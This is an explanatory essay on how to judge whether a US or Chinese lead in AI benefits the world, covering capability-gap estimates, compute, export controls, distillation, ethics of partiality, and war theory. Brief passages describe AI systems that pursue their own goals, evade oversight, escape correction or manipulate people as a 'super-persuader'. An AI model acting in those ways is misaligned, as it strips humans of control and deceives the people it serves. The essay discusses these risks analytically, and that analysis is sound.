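# Criteria for Judging Whether a National Lead in AI Is Good for the World

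## What is a national lead in AI, and how large is the present one?

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country or bloc of allies is ahead of its nearest rival in developing or using advanced AI. The phrase nearly always concerns the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models. Governments and AI companies often argue that their own country must lead and that the rest of the world would be better off if it did.

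A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its internal parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

People argue over a lead of a few months because of what AI may become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. An intelligence explosion would be rapid, self-reinforcing progress because AI does the research that improves AI. A country that entered an intelligence explosion six months early might come out much further ahead than six months of ordinary progress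 would put it. The most extreme lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world.

### Ahead in what?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence concerns which countries develop the most capable models. Domestic adoption concerns how well a country works AI into its own businesses and public services, and global distribution concerns whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on. Resilience, which the paper discusses only briefly, is the ability to stay politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects capability to drive adoption and sales, but it concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying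 them faster and selling them more cheaply.

Different countries can lead on different fronts, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks this may already be happening. In remarks to Bloomberg that a Russian news agency summarised (Прайм's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026)), he warned that America could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world, because Chinese firms are spreading cheap models across developing countries. But China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates by a research group that tracks the field. So even in distribution, which country leads may depend on whether one measures revenue or uptake.

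Arguments about the lead also tend to bring in facts that are only loosely connected with it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives the example of electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and commentators treat this as a sign that China will win, though most of that power goes to industry and none of it replaces the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

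### How many months?

The usual measure of the lead in models is how long ago American models could do what the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI calculates this from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score. For each day, it finds the last time the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and it has never fallen below four months.

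Those data stop around December 2025, but newer estimates are similar. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months, with a chance that the gap will now grow to nine.

Mozilla's figure measures the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, which is slightly different from the gap between countries. The two have looked similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. They would diverge if Chinese companies kept their best models private, which Anthropic thinks they are starting to do.

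There are other reasons to handle the months with care:

- The index dates models by public release. American companies often use their strongest models internally for months first, and ChinaTalk's author adds about two months to the lead on that account.
- The gap depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has them trailing closed ones by four months in general capability as of May 2026, but by six to seven months in cyber capability as of October.
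- Developers can tune a model to well-known tests. The analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.
- A month is not a fixed quantity of progress. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind, fewer than earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

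### What government testers find

Governments run their own tests, partly to avoid the problem of tuning. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in aggregate across several fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks it matched a model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

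The individual scores are more instructive than the averages. All figures are percentages, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are American.

| CAISI test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing known bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
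| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores near the maximum on the mathematics test, so the test can no longer separate them. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, the American models score nearly twice as high. Someone could use this table to argue for either parity or a commanding lead, depending on which test they cited.

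Government tests have limitations too. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers may get less than these scores imply. CAISI also belongs to the government of one of the two competitors. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has less at stake, reached similar results. NDTV reports that it estimated leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber work.

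### The case for near parity

However, a widely repeated statement in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The American lead in March was 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a similar figure of about 3%.

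The Stanford number rests on Arena, a website where people see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% appears to be those 39 points as a share of the total score, which means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Votes on everyday requests also don't show much about hard tasks, because two models of very different ability can both write a decent email.

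Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also based its headline on Arena, where Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at one kind of programming, building web pages and other things that users see. The result was real, but the headline overstated it. By late November, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware, though the firm had recently changed its method in a way that lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat.

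### Share of compute

The American lead looks far larger when measured by chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The location of chips is a poor guide to who can use them, however, because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that these companies can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including rented and smuggled chips, with a wide margin of error. National shares also combine chips used for very different purposes, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier companies. Comparing the top companies on each side is more informative about the competition over models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work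 ChinaTalk's December article summarises, puts the American advantage in compute between those companies at about 16 to 1.

A 16-fold advantage in compute goes with a lead of only six or seven months, partly because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. The institute calculates that, on past trends, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling of compute. The actual lead is about half that, and most explanations of the shortfall begin with distillation.

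### Export controls and distillation

The main policy that widens the gap is export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, or the machines that make them, to other countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes American controls at several points in the supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. A third set of limits covers the best finished chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese counterpart, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

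Chinese developers can get around the export controls on chips by smuggling or renting them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Renting is the bigger channel because the rules long covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia chips and planned to fly home with the result. Washington tightened the rules on rentals in November 2026.

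Distillation narrows the gap. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines it as prompting one AI model to produce outputs that are used to train another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions (CNAS, 2026). Distillation also helps a developer that is behind, because frontier companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and learns from its successes. A rival that trains on the finished answers avoids most of that computation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

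The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about six and a half months, which would account for the missing half of the lead. By the arithmetic above, that is equivalent to China's companies having four times as many chips.

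The evidence for this estimate is thin, and not everyone accepts the explanation behind it. Chan testified to a committee of the House of Representatives that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers have made genuine innovations. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and puts the words "intellectual property theft" in quotation marks. The accusing companies also compete with the firms they accuse. The next year should test the estimate. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the estimate is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow.

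If much of China's progress comes from following the United States, the present gap is a bad guide to what would happen if the United States changed speed, because a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down. For this reason, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States.

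### How much does being ahead matter?

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chinese companies would then not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies did not follow or copy American ones. That is near the bottom of Anthropic's range, so its goal amounts to stopping nearly all of the following and copying and then widening the lead further.

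The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that a lead of any size would matter as much as this implies. In *Who'll win AI race?*, a Harvard Gazette interview from September 2026, Furman says that the race has no finish line. Anthropic's paper says the same, but the two disagree about who needs the best model. Furman compares AI companies to makers of ever faster cars, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers and everyone else is content with 100. Furman grants that a country needs the very best model for some cutting-edge research and for cybersecurity and military uses, where results depend on how its systems compare with its rival's. The wider economy, in Furman's view, depends much more on how people use AI. Furman also thinks that knowledge in this field is almost impossible to contain, so a country can perhaps protect only "a small edge".

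The present evidence partly supports both sides. Cheap Chinese models are gaining users in many countries even though they trail the frontier, as Furman's comparison would predict. Yet the companies with the best models collect about ten times the revenue of their Chinese rivals, which is odd if most customers don't need the better performance. The two sides are close on security, where a lead of even a few months may matter.

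"America leads in AI" is too vague to judge. The leader might be the United States, the group of allies that makes the advanced chips, or two or three companies in California. Judging whether a lead is good for the world requires specifying who leads, over whom, in what and by how much. For example, "The best released American models are about seven months ahead of China's in general capability" specifies all four.

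## What does "good for the world" mean here, and where do the criteria come from?

A lead in AI could be good for the country that holds it, for that country's allies, or for everyone in the world, with each person counted equally. A lead can be good for one of these groups and not another, though speeches about AI leadership tend not to distinguish them. For example, Britain and Canada gave research and some scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but the United States then kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Even close allies who helped to build that lead did not share in it, and whether it was good for the rest of humanity is a further question.

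"Good for the world" here means good for everyone, with each person counted equally. The standard is demanding, but governments and companies invite it when they say their lead would benefit everyone. A government could reply that its first duty is to its own citizens, and political philosophers have argued for decades about how far that is true.

### May a government put its own citizens first?

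On the impartial view, a person's interests matter equally wherever they live. Peter Singer defended a strong version of this view in 1972. He argued that anyone who could easily save a child from drowning in a shallow pond must do so, and that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards people starving abroad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces most of the modern debate to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that economic inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members as much as possible, a rule known as the difference principle. Critics known as cosmopolitans, such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, asked why this kind of justice should stop at the border, since nobody chooses where to be born.

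*Law of Peoples* (Bernstein, 2011), an encyclopedia entry on Rawls's 1999 book of that name, lists what Rawls defended for the world as a whole, including limits on state sovereignty, basic human rights for everyone, and a duty to assist struggling societies. Under that duty, rich countries must help a society only until it can run decent institutions of its own, and they may remain far richer afterward.

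Freeman (2006) defends Rawls on this point in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, arguing that the difference principle is a rule for designing property law and other economic institutions. It therefore needs a legislature to apply it to a legal system, and no feasible world state could supply either. A very large AI lead might weaken this defence. If one country's AI systems ran much of the world's economy, its laws would shape economic life everywhere, and foreigners could reasonably ask that those laws take their interests into account.

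The British philosopher David Miller defends partiality on other grounds in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005). He argues that people may owe more to fellow citizens because national attachments are valuable in themselves and make democracy and social justice possible. But he balances this against duties to respect human rights everywhere, including by not harming people, and to deal fairly with foreigners.

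For AI, the two views disagree mainly about sharing wealth. Under Miller's limits, a leading government could spend the profits of AI on its own pensioners first, but it could hardly expose foreigners to a serious risk of war or uncontrolled AI for its own gain. The disagreement about wealth also shrinks as the leader gets richer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year. In 2017, the same payment would have taken more than twice the world's output. A government that puts its own citizens first would have had a good excuse for refusing to share on that scale in 2017, but would have almost none after such growth.

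### Better than what?

Judging a lead also requires a baseline, meaning an alternative to compare it with. Belfield writes that the costs, benefits and risks of an AI project "cannot be assessed in isolation", and the same is true of a lead.

Whether a national lead in AI counts as better or worse depends on what it is compared with. Suppose someone rates outcomes from 0 to 10 and gives an American lead 5, a Chinese lead 2 and a joint project of the two countries 8. (These numbers are invented, and a reader in Beijing might swap the first two.) The American lead is three points better than a Chinese one and three points worse than the joint project. The argument "If we don't build it, they will" is persuasive mostly because it treats the rival's lead as the only alternative.

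The joint project might never happen. If a failed attempt would give China the lead, and the chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*). That beats a guaranteed American lead only when *p* is above 50%. But if failure would leave the two countries about level, and near parity rates 4, *p* only needs to be above 25%. So two people who rate every outcome the same can still disagree about policy, because they expect different things to happen if talks fail.

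### How AI arrives, or who gets it first

*How to make the best of the most important century?*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts two "frames" for thinking about AI that could automate scientific research. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too fast or too recklessly, so countries should coordinate and take their time. The "competition" frame focuses on which governments and companies develop it first, because they would make the crucial decisions afterwards.

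Within the caution frame, Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go, from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI. AI systems pursue objectives of their own and push humans aside or wipe them out.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. Rival countries have AI that can copy itself without limit, and they race to outgrow one another, perhaps to the point of war. One regime might end up in permanent control.
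3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and agree on limits, for example on how many digital people (minds that run on computers) each may create.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what future they want.

This ranking doesn't name any country. A national lead matters only if it changes how likely the four outcomes are, and it could make either the better or the worse ones more likely. Rushing to get ahead raises the risk of misaligned AI, but Karnofsky allows that someone who favours caution might want to rush now so that one country gets far enough ahead to slow down later.

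Karnofsky puts serious weight on both frames but expects people to overrate competition. His reasons are that helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, that people are too sure who the good guys are, and that speeding up a favoured country or company pays well. These reasons suggest bias but don't show that the competition frame is wrong. Whether it is right depends largely on how hard it is to build AI that does what people intend, a technical problem known as alignment. If alignment is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably control it, so the main question becomes who that is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which respondents' estimates of the existential risk from alignment problems ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

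### Standards for people who disagree

Bostrom and colleagues wanted standards that people with very different politics could accept. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever someone already believes, rather than defending a moral theory. For example, a socialist and a libertarian disagree about how much weight governments should give economic equality today. In the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, the right weight for each would depend on the weight they started with, but both weights may change in the same direction, such as by increasing by the same amount.

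They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political views, and the arrows show which way each view should shift. The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, they could only list the implications one by one.

Their desiderata, or desirable qualities, come under four headings:

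- **Efficiency** concerns the size of the pie. It covers fast progress, safe AI, an orderly transition, and the ability to step in if failures of cooperation threaten catastrophe.
- **Allocation** concerns who gets what. Everyone who bears the risk should get some of the benefit, causes that cost almost nothing to satisfy should get at least that much, and wealth and power should not concentrate or change hands more than necessary.
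- **Population** concerns new beings, especially digital minds that might be able to suffer. People should not mistreat them, or copy them so fast that incomes collapse or the copies outvote everyone else.
- **Process** concerns how people make the decisions. Those in charge need wisdom and technical understanding, and they must be able to act quickly and adapt old rules.

The allocation heading is the most directly relevant to claims that a lead benefits everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a distant country builds superintelligence, she bears her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the gains.

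The list contains arguments both for and against a large national lead. Bostrom and colleagues think preventing a catastrophe might require favoring a path that gives someone a decisive strategic advantage. But they also want to limit the concentration of power, and such an advantage would be an extreme case of it.

A footnote in Bostrom and colleagues' chapter may be more useful here than their list. They write that superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but they refuse to turn this into a recommendation because nobody would want everyone to follow it. "Our country should lead" seems to fail the same test. If every country adopted it, they would race, and at most one could win. A claim to lead passes only if it rests on a reason that outsiders could also accept, such as a better safety record.

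Shared standards have limits, though. In a comment on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a forum summary of the chapter, one reader objected that the same facts matter in different ways to different people. Someone who cares about material consumption and someone who cares about dignity and relationships may have little in common for shared criteria to reflect.

### What to want from an AI project

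Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts with the more concrete question of which properties people should want in a project to build advanced AI. The table gives Belfield's ranking of three kinds of Western project, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private companies | One national government | US-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
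| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no deployment before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: little risk of provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements, and Belfield favours the alliance, which ranks highest. The comparison also leaves out any project that includes China, which might do even better on peace but worse on feasibility. Still, it shows that the length of a lead is not enough to judge it by, because a government project and an allied project could produce leads of the same length, and Belfield ranks them at opposite ends on three of the seven properties.

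### The four criteria

Most of what these writers want comes down to four things: peace between great powers, safe development, no lock-in, and shared prosperity.

Belfield lists peace explicitly, and Karnofsky's adversarial outcome is so bad partly because it lacks peace. Safe development appears in all three works. Belfield's security and non-adversarial properties belong mostly under peace and safe development, because theft and racing are bad mainly for what they lead to. The criterion of no lock-in combines Karnofsky's fear of a permanent regime, Belfield's concern about misuse, and the limits on concentrated power that Bostrom and colleagues want. Shared prosperity comes from Bostrom and colleagues' principle that everyone at risk should benefit, and from Belfield's definition of legitimacy.

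The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all work on extreme risks from AI and Karnofsky cites the Bostrom chapter. Rawls adds some independent support, since he was not writing about AI but also wanted limits on war and a duty to help poor societies.

| Criterion | Bad outcome | Can people reverse it? | Possible early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace between great powers | War between states such as the United States and China | They can end a war and rebuild, but not bring back the dead. Recovery from a large nuclear war might take generations or never come | Threats against chip factories or data centres; military alerts; an end to talks |
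| Safe development | Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them | By definition, no | Models that evade oversight in tests; developers who skip or shorten testing to keep up |
| No lock-in | Some values or rulers become practically impossible to displace for a very long time | By definition, not for a very long time | A few people control the strongest models; AI replaces the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need |
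| Shared prosperity | The leader gets rich while others gain little or lose | Mostly yes, through later transfers, though too late for some | Prices and access abroad; lost jobs and wages; how much the leader gives away |

The early signs vary in quality. Wages and prices appear in public statistics, but companies hold much of the evidence about safety. Peace is especially hard to judge, because a year without a war is weak evidence of how close one came. Lock-in would probably develop through steps that each have an innocent explanation, such as a government automating its police to save money.

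Reversibility matters because there is time to correct a mistake about sharing wealth, while correcting a loss of control may be impossible. Averaging scores on the four criteria would therefore be a poor way to judge a lead, though reversibility alone doesn't settle which criterion should take priority when they conflict.

The four criteria leave out some items from the published lists. Feasibility is part of choosing the baseline. Speed counts under prosperity, since a cure that arrives ten years late cannot help people who died waiting. The most serious omission is the treatment of digital minds. If such minds can suffer, an impartial standard should count them, and national competition could harm them. Bostrom and colleagues warn that countries which protect digital workers might lose business to countries that don't. But nobody yet knows how to tell which systems, if any, can suffer,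 so it is hard to judge a lead by how it would affect them.

### Should legitimacy be a fifth criterion?

A leading country might avoid war, keep AI safe, leave the future open and share the wealth, all without asking anyone else. The girl in Azerbaijan would then receive compensation for a risk that other people chose to take with her life. Many people would still see something wrong with this, and Belfield suggests that changes this profound may require democratic consent.

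Making this a criterion raises difficulties, however. People value political participation partly because it brings in information and protects everyone's interests. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a superintelligent system might do both better than a vote could, which would leave only the value of participation for its own sake. Advanced AI could also make consent meaningless. They imagine a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. A country that had one could get the whole world to agree to its plans, whatever they were.

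A demand for consent also counts against nearly every available baseline, because nobody has consented to a rival's lead or to near parity either. For these reasons, legitimacy seems to fit better beside the four criteria than among them. It concerns how the world reaches the outcomes that the four describe. A lead that lacks legitimacy may still be the best option available, but the leader can't honestly claim to act on the world's behalf.

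### Whom do people trust?

Surveys give some idea of what people outside the leading countries would accept. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, along with a separate American sample. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, according to the chapter *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Slightly more, 55%, trusted their own government, though *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

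A year later the order was almost the reverse. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. This survey covered different countries from the earlier one, most of them middle-income, where people tend to like China more, so the change in order is not evidence of a swing towards China.

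Some of these answers may have little to do with AI. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. General opinion of China and the United States has also changed quickly. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports that China now has the better image in most of the 36 countries surveyed, while the United States was still ahead a year earlier. If trust in a country's AI rules follows its general popularity, one election could make its lead stop looking legitimate.

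The results also depend on the question. The London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, about AI models instead of regulation. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) of +22 for Japanese models, +16 for American ones and −8 for Chinese ones. So people may prefer American AI products without trusting the US government to regulate AI.

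People also don't necessarily want governments or companies to be in charge. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies, 58% had at least moderate confidence in their own government to develop and use AI in the public interest, and 64% said the same of big technology companies. Confidence in universities and healthcare institutions was much higher. Across all 47 countries, 76% wanted international law to regulate AI.

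None of these surveys asked whether people would accept another country's lead. Pew's medians also don't meet an impartial standard, because they weight countries equally regardless of population, so India has no more influence on them than Greece.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the question because they made people choose. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, varying whether each put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, although the difference was not statistically significant in China. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large. It appeared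 in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa, but not in the two countries competing to lead, where Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

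## Does a lead make war between great powers more or less likely?

Political scientists have two classic, contradictory answers to this question. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is safest when one state is clearly stronger than its rivals. The weaker states don't attack because they would lose, and the strongest rarely has to fight to get its way. He thought the danger came when a dissatisfied challenger had almost caught up. On this view, a large American lead in AI would help keep the peace, and a closing gap with China would be worrying.

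Balance-of-power theorists, such as Kenneth Waltz, expect a large lead to make war more likely. Other states can't be sure how a much stronger state will use its power, so they arm themselves and form alliances against it. When two sides are about equal, neither can count on winning, so both have reason to be careful.

Both answers depend on how far ahead the leader is, but more recent theories of war put more weight on how quickly the gap is changing. These theories are useful for AI, where a lead of a few months might suddenly become much larger.

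### Why would states fight at all?

War destroys things, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to agree on such a split.

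One cause of war is that states know things about their own strength that they can't or won't reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

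The other reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides know of a deal they would prefer to war, but at least one of them can't trust the other to keep it. Fearon compares states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

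A large advantage from striking first can make every deal unstable. Suppose country A would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if its rival did, and war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. A will attack if a deal gives it less than 60% of the prize, and its rival will attack if the deal gives A more than 50%, so any split gives at least one of them a reason to attack. In Fearon's model this happens whenever the advantage of going first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

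*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the expectation of decline can also lead a state to war. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but both sides know it can demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain preventive wars, wars over first-strike advantages, and disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights.

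These wars can happen even if both sides know everything about each other. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which kept making concessions for years while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It went to war after it had become more certain, because it concluded that it could not live with his aims.

### A worked example

Two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. The prize is worth 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Whoever wins a war keeps all of it. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 5 minus the losses from the war.

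Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.1 next year. To keep the peace this year, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. From next year on, it will concede only a tenth of the prize each year, and those later shares are together worth 0.9 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, so it does better by fighting if its losses from war would be less than 3.1.

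If the chance will fall only to 0.4, the later shares are worth 3.6 and peace is worth up to 4.6. War now is better than peace only if the losses from it are less than 0.4. The rising state might gladly promise more to avoid a war, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise.

With these numbers, war pays when its cost is below

9 × (the expected fall in the chance of winning) − (1 − the chance of winning now).

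An expected fall in a state's chance of winning counts nine times as much as its present chance. A strong state whose chance will slip from 0.8 to 0.7 gains from war only if the war costs less than 0.7. A state whose chance will drop from 0.5 to 0.1 could gain from a war more than four times as costly. So the size of the expected shift matters more than who is ahead today.

Speed also matters, but showing this requires a version closer to Powell's model. In that version, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, and the stronger side later offers only what the weaker side could get by fighting. The figures are different, but they follow the same pattern.

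| Expected change in the chance of winning | War pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.4 next year | 29% of the prize |
| From 0.5 to 0.1 in four yearly steps of 0.1 | 29% of the prize |
| From 0.5 to 0.1 next year | 76% of the prize |

A slow decline is less dangerous because the declining state can still threaten war for years, and so keeps getting concessions.

The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that both states know the odds exactly, that the shift is certain, and that leaders care only about a war's average payoff, not its risk. A state that declines in peace still gets a small share every year, whereas one that feared for its survival might accept a far more destructive war. The prize also doesn't grow in peacetime, though AI might make both countries much richer.

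For AI, this means a steady lead is less dangerous than one that looks about to become decisive. The current American lead of several months has not given China an obvious reason to attack. If Chinese leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion in California next year, their situation would resemble the one in the bottom row of the table.

### Would a rival attack an AI project?

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that a rival who accepts the same assumptions has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second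 assumption. The leader might keep its project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or the rival might expect to win, which is plausible only if the race is close.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the conflict would stay short of all-out war. The leader's statements about its aims could make that gamble more tempting. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

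Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if AI improves military power gradually, because rivals could then keep up and would have much less reason to attack. It is still a good reply to anyone who thinks that superintelligence would bring military dominance and that racing to it is safe. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did.

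*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence, also finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

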